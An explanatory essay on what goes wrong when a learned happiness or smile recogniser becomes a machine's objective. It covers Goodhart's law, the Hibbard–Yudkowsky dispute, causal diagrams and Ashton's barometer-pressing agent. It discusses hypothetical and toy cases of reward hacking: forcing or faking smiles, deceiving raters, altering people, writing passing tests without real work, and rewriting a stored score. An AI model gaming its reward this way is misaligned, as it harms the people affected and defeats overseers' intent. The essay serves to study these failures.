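# Detecting a human state and producing it: what happens when a learned classifier becomes the objective

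## What a learned recogniser is and what changes when its score becomes a goal

A recogniser is a program that has learned from examples to score how strongly its input shows some state or category. Spam filters are recognisers, and so are programs that find faces in a phone's camera image or predict which of two written answers a reader will prefer. People mostly use recognisers to sort or count things, but they can also give the score to another system as its objective, so that the system acts in whatever way raises it. That system may raise the score without bringing about the state the score stands for, even when the recogniser is very accurate in ordinary use.

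A program that looks at photographs of faces and labels them "happy" or "not happy" is enough to show how the problem arises.

### Learning from labelled faces

To build such a program, developers collect many photographs and pay people to label each one. The program receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. It uses many adjustable weights to combine these numbers into a single score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the program prints "happy"; otherwise it prints "not happy". At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the answers. Training means running the program on the labelled photographs and adjusting the weights until the scores mostly agree with the labels.

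*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a very simple machine of this kind, the Perceptron. It took images of 20 by 20 pixels, multiplied each pixel by its own weight and added up the results. A positive total meant one class, and any other total meant the other. Each wrong answer led to a small correction of the weights. Modern image programs pass the numbers through many layers of such sums, but the principle is much the same. Nobody writes down what a smile looks like, and the program picks up whatever regularities in the pixels go along with the label, including ones that no person would have thought of.

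So it matters a great deal what the labels record. AffectNet, a well-known collection of faces, is a good example of how people produce them. In *AffectNet*, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) report that they gathered more than a million images by typing emotion-related phrases such as "joyful girl" into three search engines. Twelve trained annotators then labelled 450,000 of them. The annotators saw only the picture and could not ask the person in it how he or she had felt. On 36,000 images that two annotators labelled independently, they chose the same category 60.7% of the time. Agreement was 79.6% for "happy", one of the easier categories.

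A label of "happy" therefore means that the face looked happy to somebody. Happiness is the state, and the smile that the annotator saw is a sign of it that the program can read. The two often go together, which is why the program is useful, but they can differ a good deal. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured the difference for speech and text (not for faces). On a set of unscripted monologues, models trained on observers' labels were fairly good at predicting how positive other observers would rate a speaker's emotion, with agreement of up to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement with the speakers' own reports was about 0.3, and for how calm or excited the speakers felt it was close to zero. The gap was much smaller for acted conversations whose speakers rated themselves after watching the recording, and it also shrank when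 speakers talked about something personally important. How well an observer's label matches a feeling seems to depend heavily on the situation.

Suppose the program gives scores between 0 and 1 and its makers have calibrated it well. Among photographs like those in the pile, about nine in ten of those that score 0.9 will then carry the label "happy". The score measures how likely the label is, not how happy the person is. AffectNet's annotators were told to choose the category the face depicted and disregard its intensity, so a program trained on those categories learns to tell happy-looking faces from the rest. A face that scores 0.99 is a clearer case than one that scores 0.9, and the person may be no happier. This doesn't matter when the program merely sorts photographs, but it does when somebody wants the score to be as high as possible, because a higher score then has to mean a better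 result.

### What accuracy on unseen photographs tells us

A program could easily get every training photograph right by storing each one with its label. To find out whether a program has learned anything that carries over to new faces, its makers set some of the labelled photographs aside before training and test the program on them afterwards. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The program's held-out accuracy is the share of the set-aside photographs that it labels correctly.

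The claim that the face program gets 95 in every 100 right is about a population, like the result of an opinion poll. *Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes, explains the similarity with an invented study of the 31,000 residents of Princeton. Researchers pick 200 residents at random and use 160 of them to fit a rule that predicts body weight from height, exercise and calories eaten. They then test the rule on the other 40. Because those 40 are a random sample of the town, the rule's average error on them is a fair estimate of its average error across the town, though chance can skew it, as it can a poll. The estimate may not hold for people in Timbuktu, because none of them were sampled.

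For the face program, the source of the photographs plays the role of the town. The training distribution is the range of pictures this source yields and how often it yields each kind. Held-out photographs come from the same source, so held-out accuracy describes how well the program does on pictures from that source. Course slides from the University of Washington make the same point using hospitals. If a model learns to read X-rays from a few hospitals and is tested on a randomly held-out part of those X-rays, the result is a guide to how it will do in those hospitals but may be a poor guide to how it will do in a new one.

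Faces are a hard case. *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (2021) reports that programs trained on one collection of faces and tested on another had an average accuracy of 42.0% across 12 collections. There were seven expressions to choose from, so guessing would give about 14%. The models are some years old, and training on several collections together improved the results. But researchers had put together all of these collections of human faces for the same purpose, so the change of source was mild.

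Held-out accuracy has another limit that is easier to overlook. It is an average, so rare kinds of input hardly affect it. The rule in the Princeton University example could be badly wrong about everyone taller than seven feet and still pass its test, because so few people are that tall. Similarly, a face program with 95% accuracy may give absurd scores to some kind of picture that turns up once in a hundred thousand, and the test would almost certainly miss it.

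It may also give absurd scores to kinds of pictures missing from its training data. When Mollahosseini and colleagues collected AffectNet, they excluded search results for terms such as "cartoon" and "drawing", and their annotators labelled any that slipped through "Non-face". The annotators gave the same label to unnaturally distorted faces, even when they could still make out an expression. If a happiness program is trained only on the ordinary expression categories, its training data contains no examples that would teach it to give drawings or distorted faces low scores, so its scores for them are whatever its weights happen to produce.

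### Measuring, selecting and optimising

The same face program, with the same weights, can serve three quite different purposes.

A museum might put a camera at its exit and record what share of departing visitors the program labels "happy". The museum is measuring, because the program has no effect on the visitors' faces. Some scores will be wrong, but as long as the visitors resemble the people in the training photographs, the held-out test gives a reasonable estimate of how often this happens, and the museum can allow for it.

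A picture editor might run the program over 10,000 photographs in an archive and keep the ten with the highest scores. Selecting photographs this way is more vulnerable to the program's errors than measuring is, because the ten winners are not typical. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Some of the ten will show very happy-looking people, and others may be there because an odd shadow fell across the mouth. A larger archive holds more such oddities for the program to rank at the top. Still, the editor can only choose from photographs that already exist, and the program's scores were not used to make them.

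Now suppose a machine has the score as its goal and can act on the world in front of the camera. It might tell the visitor a joke, ask for a smile or pay for one. It could adjust the lighting so that mouths appear to turn upwards. If it has access to the camera's output, it could change the pixels directly or replace the visitor's face with another image. Acting so that the score rises is called optimising. Of the three, only the machine controls what the recogniser sees, because the museum takes whatever faces arrive and the editor discards most of an existing pile.

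A computer can draw a face, read its score, alter the drawing slightly and keep the change if the score went up, repeating this many thousands of times. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on kinds of optimisation, would class this search as selection, because the computer tries out candidates and only the final one counts. To understand what a score means, though, it is more useful to ask where the candidates come from. The editor's photographs already existed, whereas the computer makes its own pictures and uses the score to guide how it makes them, so here it counts as optimising, like the joke-telling machine.

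Measuring can also turn into optimising without anyone planning it. *Considering the Environment*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay their loans and applicants in trainers tend not to. When the lender starts approving loans by footwear, every applicant soon wears Oxfords, but none has become more creditworthy. The lender only scored whoever applied, but the applicants changed their shoes to raise their scores. The museum would have the same problem if it started paying its guides according to how happy departing visitors looked.

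Once somebody is acting on the score, the held-out test is of little use. It estimated how well the program performs on photographs from a particular source, showing people who were not trying to change its output. The Princeton University notes extend their invented study to illustrate this. In the town, people who eat more and exercise less weigh more. Suppose gaining weight becomes fashionable, and everyone sets out to eat more and exercise less. According to the notes, the fitted rule does not predict that many of them will gain weight, because the researchers fitted and tested it on people who were living as they normally did.

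We know from physiology that people who eat more and exercise less generally gain weight. The fitted rule only records which quantities went together in the town, and it would look the same if the causation ran in the other direction or if a third factor caused both. Hardt and Recht conclude more generally that moving from prediction to successful action is delicate. One can try the action and see what happens, or one can reason about causes, which always requires assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm.

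The face program's training likewise gives no information about whether a given way of raising the score will also make anybody happier. A good joke probably will, and a payment for smiling probably won't, except perhaps through the money. So for any objective built from a recogniser, the question is when a rise in the score means a rise in happiness.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. In the case of the face program, the regularity is the link between score and happiness, and the pressure comes from the machine whose goal is to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four mechanisms by which such links fail, add that the danger grows with the power used to raise the measure. A machine that controls the lighting, the camera and the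 visitor's pay can go wrong in many more ways than one that can only choose between two jokes.

A high score can occur without happiness in two ways. A person may smile without being happy, as when a bored visitor smiles for money and the program correctly detects the smile. There may also be no smile at all, as when the machine finds a pattern of pixels that the program scores above every real smile but that nobody would take for one.

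The two failures need different fixes. Better training might teach the program to reject the strange pattern, and the machine would then have to search for another. No improvement in smile detection would help with the bored visitor, because no camera could distinguish that smile from a genuine one.

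## The proposal to reward a machine for recognised happiness, and the dispute over it

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, who wrote a column on computer visualisation from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested that machines far more intelligent than people should take their values from a recogniser of human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered that such a machine would destroy the world. Their dispute involves both smiles without happiness and patterns that a recogniser accepts when nobody is smiling. The two argued by email in June 2006 without agreeing, and in 2022 people were still disputing what each of them had shown.

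### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, started from the laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard thought laws were the wrong approach because they are always ambiguous, and a machine much cleverer than its makers would find the loopholes. He preferred to shape the machine's goals. A machine that learns by reinforcement tries out behaviours and repeats the ones that bring reward, so its designers can steer it by choosing what to reward.

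In his plan, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this learned recogniser into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. Once hard-wired, the recogniser would stay fixed while the rest of the machine kept learning.

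Beyond smiles, Hibbard wanted machines to learn to predict people's future happiness and to use the predictions as values, along with measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine might then earn reward by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also worried that machines rewarded for being with people might force their company on them, and suggested rewarding the machines when people wanted their company. So Hibbard knew that a machine could earn its reward in terrible ways, but he looked for the danger mainly in how to add up different people's happiness, and much less in how the machine recognises happiness or brings it about.

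### The galaxy of smiley faces

Yudkowsky discussed the proposal in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008), which he had circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If it did, and if the machine were powerful enough, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The pictures would be tiny because smaller ones take less matter to make. If every recognised smile counts and a few molecules are enough to make one, a given amount of matter yields far more reward as smileys than as living people.

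This question came with a story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky tells in full in *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay about the dispute. In the story, researchers had 200 photographs, half showing camouflaged tanks among trees and half showing only trees. They trained a neural network on 100 of them, and it correctly classified the other 100. When the Pentagon tried the network on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

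Yudkowsky writes that he has come across several versions of this story but has never found an original source. Because it is unverified, it cannot count as evidence that any network failed in this way. It still works as an illustration, because the held-out photographs in the story had the same weather as the training photographs and so could not expose the mistake.

### Was the machine supposed to be stupid?

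Hibbard opened the exchange with an email on 5 June 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*, in which he wrote that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will be possible to build a system that recognises human expressions more accurately than people do and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page he posted as a standing answer, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the machine has to be intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face.

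Hibbard is partly right. Trainers can put smileys among the negative examples, and even simple networks can learn the difference.

The 2001 design does not involve this contradiction, because its recogniser comes from the relatively simple machines and then stays fixed. The later machine's intelligence improves its predictions and plans, but not the recogniser. In his reply of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky stressed that the machine is its code, and is not given the code to review and send back if the code does the wrong thing. A chemist who knows exactly what is in a diet drink still tastes it as sweet, because knowing about sweeteners does not change how her tongue responds. Similarly, a machine could contain a complete account of how a molecular smiley differs from a happy person and still receive as much reward from the smiley.

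Yudkowsky added that while the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get the chance to mark one as wrong. Once it can make them, he argued, the vast number of smileys would outweigh the trainers' frowns.

Hibbard did not accept this. In an email of 7 June 2006, he asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, in which a capable machine would harm people. Hibbard thought that the army's network had merely been unintelligent, and that the smiley story described a machine that was brilliant in general but made one absurd mistake. Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he meant friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person, and said an ordinary network could too. A system can tell two pictures apart just by comparing their pixels, but it needs a standard from outside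 the pictures to decide which of them counts as a smile.

### Many rules fit the same examples

To show this, Yudkowsky made up two small datasets. The first contains the labelled examples the machine learns from while it is still weak. The second contains what it encounters after becoming a superintelligence, including nanofactories, devices that assemble things molecule by molecule. The table gives the version in *Magical Categories*, with two rules a learner might have picked up.

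| Items | Dataset 1 (labelled) | Dataset 2 (new) | Rule people intended | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3, positive | 1 | positive | positive |
| Molecular smiley faces | none | 2 | negative | positive |
| Frowns | 4, negative | 2 | negative | negative |
| Cats | 2, negative | 2 | negative | negative |
| A boat and a car | 2, negative | none | negative | negative |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | none | 4 | negative | negative |

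Both rules match all eleven labels in the first dataset, so nobody could tell from those labels which one the machine had learned. That depends on how the machine generalises, but Yudkowsky argues that which rule is correct depends on what people want.

Yudkowsky also counts the possible rules for sorting pictures into positive and negative. To take a small case, a picture of four pixels, each black or white, can have 16 forms, and there are 65,536 ways (2 to the power of 16) to sort them. If somebody labels ten of the pictures, six remain open, so 64 sortings (2 to the power of 6) agree with every label. For each open picture, 32 of those sortings make it positive and 32 make it negative. Each further label halves the number of sortings that fit, but leaves the remaining pictures as open as before. Yudkowsky's own example is a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels, which can have 2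 to the power of 65,536 forms. The number of sortings is 2 to the power of that number, so any collection of labelled photographs that people could assemble would still leave an enormous number that fit.

The count proves that examples alone never determine how to classify a new case, but not that a machine will classify it wrongly. Every learning method favours some rules over others. Researchers call this its inductive bias, and without it the face program could not classify any new face. People have inductive biases too, and theirs are similar enough that they mostly agree on what a smile is. The smiley-face objection therefore depends on the further premise that the machine's bias will differ from people's in cases that matter.

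Hibbard attacked that premise in an email of 15 June 2006, and this was a better reply than his charge of contradiction. He wrote that people constantly rely on one another to classify things in the same way, and that they are nearly unanimous about what is a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for classifying as people do will learn to do so. He also accepted Yudkowsky's correction that one should speak of classifying as humans do rather than of recognising accurately.

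Hibbard accepted that people disagree about ambiguous cases, and claimed only that the machine would follow a consensus where one exists. Yudkowsky worries that powerful technology keeps producing cases on which nobody has yet formed a view. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a bitter public dispute. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn whether switching off her life support was killing, because no ancient Greek was ever in her condition and the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures. People work out such cases by moral argument when they meet them. Smileys are an easier problem because anyone who thinks of them can add them to the training data, which is impossible for cases that nobody has thought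 of.

### A perfect detector of smiles

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky assumes for the sake of argument that Hibbard succeeds, and that the machine's concept covers every human expression Hibbard would call a smile and no others. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. When it becomes powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts copying them.

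Hibbard's reply about accuracy has no bearing on this. A recogniser is correct to classify a face wired into a smile as a smiling human face, just as it is with the bored visitor who smiles for money. The smile is normally an effect of happiness, so producing it directly does not make the person happy.

Hibbard had asked for recognition of happiness, not a perfect detector of smiles. A recogniser that tracked happiness itself would give the wired face a very low score. Voices and body language would also make crude surgery easier to detect, although a sufficiently skilled machine could fake those too. The wired-face objection applies to his design only if a machine trained on expressions ends up valuing the expressions themselves.

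Yudkowsky thought it would. When a reader of the essay suggested that a superintelligence would not confuse smiling with happiness, he answered that this made Hibbard's problem worse. He argued that if smiles had reinforced the machine's behaviour and it could tell them from happiness, it would go on pursuing smiles. That seems right about a machine whose reward depends on smiles. But neither man had experiments to show whether training could instead produce a recogniser that responds to the happiness behind them.

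### Hibbard's revisions

One of Hibbard's complaints in 2006 was that Yudkowsky had attacked an idea Hibbard no longer held. In a 2004 paper, which he quoted in an email of 5 June, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with two learning processes that run side by side. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises as human. The second learns how to behave, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first recognises. By 7 June he was rejecting hard-wired recognition outright, and on 15 June he wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence based on the 2001 article.

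The revision helps with the smiley problem, because people can object to a new kind of case when it first appears and the recogniser will change. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the machine also has to recognise agreement. He imagined molecular speakers chirping approval in place of molecular smileys. In *Magical Categories*, the machine mass-produces things that resemble programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

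The design is also circular. The recogniser determines who counts as human, and is then trained on the agreement of those it counts as human. If it ever classified something non-human as human, that thing's agreement could reinforce the mistake. Hibbard's consensus protects against this as long as the agreement comes from actual people and the machine does not influence what they see or say. Yudkowsky's argument about timing also applies here. People can correct a machine while it is weak, but he did not expect them to be able to do so later.

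Hibbard also said that, to show that reinforcement must end badly, Yudkowsky should assume a machine that recognises humans and their emotions as well as any person does and relearns this as humans evolve. It should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people. It should combine people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to change how many people there are, and weigh unhappiness more heavily than happiness. It should also have models of what makes each person happy in the long term and of how people affect one another. Yudkowsky compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That was unkind, since the conditions do block several obvious disasters, and Hibbard had a fair point that a critic should address a proposal in its best form. However, the list still leaves the machine free to change what people are like.

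Six years later, Hibbard identified the same gap on his own in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He acknowledges that a machine rewarded for people's "long-term life satisfaction", his later phrase for happiness, would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He describes this as one instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which he credits to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book and a paper by Daniel Dewey, and says his newer work supersedes his proposals of 2001, 2004 and 2008. He adds that this error, which he considers the true one, makes the smiley-face argument moot.

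Hibbard's note is unusually frank, though in it he concedes nothing to Yudkowsky about smileys. The failure it describes is closer to the wired faces, since in both cases the machine gets its reward by altering people. But people with wired faces are not happy, whereas Hibbard's modified people may really be satisfied. The recogniser would then be classifying them correctly, and the outcome would still not be what anybody meant by asking for satisfaction.

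The smiley argument is no longer needed to refute the proposal, which its inventor has withdrawn. But the argument also applies to any recogniser that has learned from examples and then becomes the goal of a machine able to produce things unlike those examples.

### Happiness, or what looks happy to people

The dispute resumed in 2022, when neural networks were much more capable than they had been in 2008. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, had listed what she saw as holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. In the comments on a copy of her post on the discussion forum LessWrong, several people revisited what Hibbard and Yudkowsky had said.

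One commenter thought Yudkowsky had caricatured Hibbard's proposal. Hibbard had proposed that the machine learn happiness, and Yudkowsky replied as if it would inevitably learn something as shallow as the look of a smile. The commenter argued that deep learning had since made it plausible that a network could learn a reasonable approximation of what people want, even though nobody can define it.

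The same commenter objected to a popular defence of Yudkowsky, which holds that a superintelligence will understand what people want but will not care. That may be true of a machine that picks up human values while learning about the world. But Hibbard planned to train the recogniser first and make it the machine's goal, so the machine would care about whatever the recogniser had learned. This is a good argument, and it returns the dispute to the question of what the recogniser learns.

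Another participant found support in *Magical Categories* itself. Yudkowsky had described training a network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves as a naive way to make a chess player. Networks had since learned to play games very well from records of games. DeepMind, for instance, had reported that one network from its Go program AlphaGo won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program of good amateur strength, without searching ahead. Yudkowsky's defender replied that search was a major part of the full AlphaGo. But the essay also describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good". The participant argued that if labelled data can convey those boundaries much better than seemed likely in 2008, the danger is at least different from the one the essay described, although alignment may still be hard.

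The defender admitted that the systems of 2022 had picked up fuzzy human concepts better than most people, including Yudkowsky, had expected. He still doubted that any of them had a robust concept of happiness, partly because people do not have one themselves. His strongest argument applies even if that doubt is wrong. People make mistakes when they label training data, and a network trained to predict the labels will do better if it also predicts the mistakes, so the concept that fits best is "looks happy to people". A machine that pursued this would become very good at deceiving people. In the limit, he suggested, the result might be surprisingly close to the galaxy of smileys, with scenes that would convince a rater who watched fifteen seconds of video, even though no rater was nearby.

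This improves on the original smiley objection. The labelled examples in Yudkowsky's datasets do not cover molecular smileys, so a learner with humanlike preferences could still classify them correctly. But when a person looks happy and is not, the label is based on their appearance. Such examples favour the wrong concept, and more data of the same kind will favour it more strongly. If the mistakes are rare and irregular, a network may treat them as noise and learn something close to happiness. If they follow a pattern, as when people regularly mistake a polite smile for a glad one, a capable network will learn the pattern.

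The critic answered that the recogniser should score the machine's own predictions of the future state of the world rather than video. That would help with staged scenes, because an accurate prediction would include the fact that nobody was there. It would not fix the labels if they still came from people judging others by how they look.

Neither of the two main disputants thought that Hibbard's 2001 plan would work as written. They disagreed mainly about the order of events. The critic hoped that people could train a good enough recogniser before any machine became dangerous, while the defender expected a machine to be beyond human control well before it understood what people mean by happiness.

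## Signs and causes: why producing the sign need not produce the state

The machine in Yudkowsky's story that wires faces into permanent smiles raises its score without making anybody happier. The same can happen with any proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want, just as cooling a thermometer lowers its reading without curing the patient's fever.

Scott Garrabrant named this failure causal Goodhart in 2017. By his definition, it can occur whenever a proxy is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. Intervening to raise the proxy may then leave the goal unchanged.

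### The four types

Causal Goodhart is one of the four types that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Regressional Goodhart is the picture editor's problem, in which choosing the highest-scoring faces selects for errors that raise the score as well as for happiness. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases so unusual that the proxy no longer tracks the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, people with different goals exploit the proxy, as when people in India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

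Regressional Goodhart is often mild, since the top scorers tend to be good even if they are worse than their scores suggest. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which harder selection stops helping, and can even make the outcome worse, when huge errors are common enough compared with huge real successes.

Unlike the regressional and extremal types, the causal type requires an action. The picture editor has not made anybody smile, so the smiles in the archive still have their usual causes.

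### Three small diagrams

A causal diagram shows the quantities of interest, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A proxy can cause the goal, result from it, or share a cause with it.

| The proxy is | Diagram | What happens to the goal if someone raises only the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| a cause of the goal | sleep → happiness | it rises, as long as more sleep still helps |
| an effect of the goal | happiness → smile | it stays the same |
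| an effect of something that also causes the goal | good code ← careful work → tests | it stays the same |

The last row comes from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which discusses language models that write software. Careful programmers tend to produce both good code and plenty of tests. A model told to add tests can write passing tests without working carefully, and the code is then no better.

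In all three rows, the proxy is a useful sign of the goal for someone who only observes. As with the Princeton rule for body weight, the observer cannot tell from accurate predictions which diagram is right.

In causal modelling, an intervention sets one quantity by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, in which the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the gas. The meat still responds to the flame, but the gas level doesn't change. In a causal diagram, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the quantity being set, so the change can affect that quantity's effects but not its usual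 causes.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation that distinguishes observing a sign from producing it. P(happy | smile) is the probability that a person is happy, given that we have seen them smile. P(happy | do(smile)) is the probability that the person is happy if somebody makes them smile. The encyclopedia gives an example in which two such probabilities differ widely. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine, and on other days both chances are 10%. So when she happens to eat a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 65%. If she instead decides whether to eat one regardless of her potassium level, the probability is 26% either way, so giving up bananas would not reduce her migraines.

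The two probabilities are easy to confuse, even in technical work. *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models* (Diaz-Uriarte, Ríos-Arroyo and Johnston, 2026) discusses how to predict what would happen if doctors blocked a particular mutation in tumours. In its example, 15% of tumours have only mutation B. Blocking a different mutation, C, should not change that figure, because C plays no part in how B arises. Predicting the effect by discarding the tumours that have C gives about 23% instead, because fewer tumours remain in the count.

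### A worked example with smiles

Suppose that half of a town's 1,000 people are happy, and that 80% of the happy people and 20% of the others are smiling. Then 400 happy people and 100 unhappy people are smiling. A smile is therefore good evidence of happiness, since P(happy | smile) is 400 out of 500, or 0.8.

Now somebody makes all 1,000 people smile. If a forced smile doesn't affect a person's mood, which is an empirical question, 500 of them are still happy, so P(happy | do(smile)) is 0.5, the same as before.

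A policy of improving people's lives, by contrast, raises the share of happy people to 70%. Happiness affects smiling as it did before, so 80% of the 700 happy people smile and 20% of the other 300 do, for a total of 620 smiles.

| | Happy | Smiling | Happy among those smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Forced smiles | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Better conditions | 70% | 62% | 90% |

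A machine that maximises the number of smiles will force people to smile, even if it could instead make everyone in town happy, because making them happy would produce only 800 smiles. Once everyone is smiling, happiness no longer affects the score, so the machine could let conditions get much worse to save money and still get the maximum score.

Replacing the smile count with an estimate of happiness doesn't help. A recogniser calibrated on the original town gives each smiling face 0.8 and every other face 0.2. Its average before any policy is 0.5, which matches the true figure. Forced smiles raise the average to 0.8, while the true figure stays at 0.5. Better conditions raise the true figure to 0.7, but the average only to 0.57. The recogniser therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, even though it made no systematic error on the population it was trained on.

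Real employers have tried something close to the first policy. Canon Information Technology, Canon's Chinese subsidiary, installed cameras that let staff into the office only if they smiled, as Newshub's *Canon only allows smiling employees into Chinese office* (2021) reported. PetaPixel's *Canon Uses AI Cameras That Only Let Smiling Workers Inside Offices* (2021) quotes Canon's hope that the technology would bring "happiness and health to everyone", and reports that some workers found it intrusive. A Tokyo railway company scored the smiles of 530 station staff each day from 0 to 100. According to Scientific American's *The science of smiles*, low scorers received automatic advice such as "Lift up your mouth corners." This advice is a sound way to raise the score, but it doesn't address how the workers feel.

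Whether this is a failure depends on what the employer wants. The Japanese supermarket chain AEON tried a smile-scoring system on about 3,400 employees in eight stores to standardise smiles and please customers. The Express Tribune's *Japanese supermarket uses AI to measure employee smiles* cites a reported improvement in "service attitude" of up to 1.6 times. If customers like being smiled at, the smile helps cause what AEON wants, and a forced smile may work nearly as well as a real one. A smile is also an effect of the employee's happiness, but the reported improvement is no evidence of whether employees were happier.

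### A dog that presses its barometer

In these cases somebody chose the wrong thing to reward. An agent can also have the right reward and make the causal mistake itself. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small simulated world to see whether standard learning programs would do so. (Campbell's law is a close relative of Goodhart's from social science.)

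A dog in a Scottish house wants a walk. High air pressure brings sunshine in the next period with a probability of 90%, and low pressure brings rain with the same probability. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. The barometer has a button that sets its next reading to high. At each step the dog can wait, press the button, leave with its coat on or leave without it. Waiting or pressing the button loses 1 point. Going out without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain. Going out with a coat earns 4 points in rain and loses 8 in sunshine.

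In the first version, the pressure is random at every step. A genuine high reading then means an 82% chance of sun, while one produced by the button means a 50% chance. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading and then go out without the coat.

Ashton trained two well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms ten times each. A2C, which learns only from the strategy it is currently following, found the best strategy every time and averaged 4.15 points. In all ten of its runs, DQN learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, averaging 2.05 points. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure itself, DQN found the best strategy in every run. In a second version, the pressure tended to persist from one step to the next. When the pressure was hidden, DQN again learned to press the button in all ten runs, and A2C never did.

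Ashton hypothesizes that this happens because DQN learns from a store of past experiences that does not record which action came before each reading. The store records both the good walks after genuine high readings and the disappointing walks after button presses as walks after a high reading. A high reading therefore looks fairly good on average, and pressing the button looks like a way to get one.

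Ashton's result shows that one standard method mistook a sign for a cause even though it acted in the world and was rewarded for the true goal. It doesn't show that learning programs in general make this mistake, since A2C got it right with the same information. The experiment was also a toy problem from 2020, with small networks on default settings, and Ashton did not test a network with a memory of its own actions.

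Better learning would have fixed the dog's problem, because the dog was rewarded for good walks and pressing the button led to bad ones. It would not change what the smile machine pursues. As Yudkowsky argued, such a machine can know the difference between smiles and happiness and still pursue smiles.

This may also settle a disagreement about what causal Goodhart is. In a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causes, and classes the causal type as an error about the structure of the causal diagram. Manheim and Garrabrant write that causal Goodhart requires no misunderstanding. Both can be right, depending on whose misunderstanding is meant. The dog has the wrong picture of its world. The smile machine need not be wrong about anything, though its designers were wrong to expect that rewarding smiles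 would produce happiness.

### Where a machine can raise the score

A chain of causes connects a person's circumstances to the recorded score. Circumstances affect happiness, to a degree that depends on the person. Happiness affects the face, the face affects the camera's image, and the recogniser turns the image into a score that a computer stores. An action at any point on this chain can raise the recorded score.

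| Where the machine acts | Example | Would a more accurate recogniser stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary causes of happiness | better pay, good company | there is nothing to stop |
| The person | a drug that makes happiness easy to trigger | no |
| The smile alone | payment, threats, surgery | only if it reads more than the smile |
| The image | a photograph held up to the camera | only if the fake differs from a real image |
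| The recogniser or its record | a rewritten score | no |

Hibbard conceded in 2012 that his approach was flawed because the system could change the person. If the drugged person really is happy, a more accurate recogniser will still classify them as happy, so the objection to drugging them has to rest on what people value.

If a recogniser judges happiness by smiles alone, detecting smiles more accurately does not stop a machine from fooling it, since a forced smile is still a smile. A recogniser that also measures the voice, the posture or the pulse is harder to fool, but these are effects of happiness too, so a machine that can control them all can still produce the signs without the happiness.

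A more accurate recogniser helps most against fake images. It can learn to reject a printed photograph or a strange pattern of pixels. But if the machine can feed in exactly the image that a happy person would have produced, no program that sees only the image can tell whether it came from a happy person.

If the machine can edit the stored score, the recogniser's quality no longer matters, because its output doesn't determine that score. Only security measures outside the recogniser can help.

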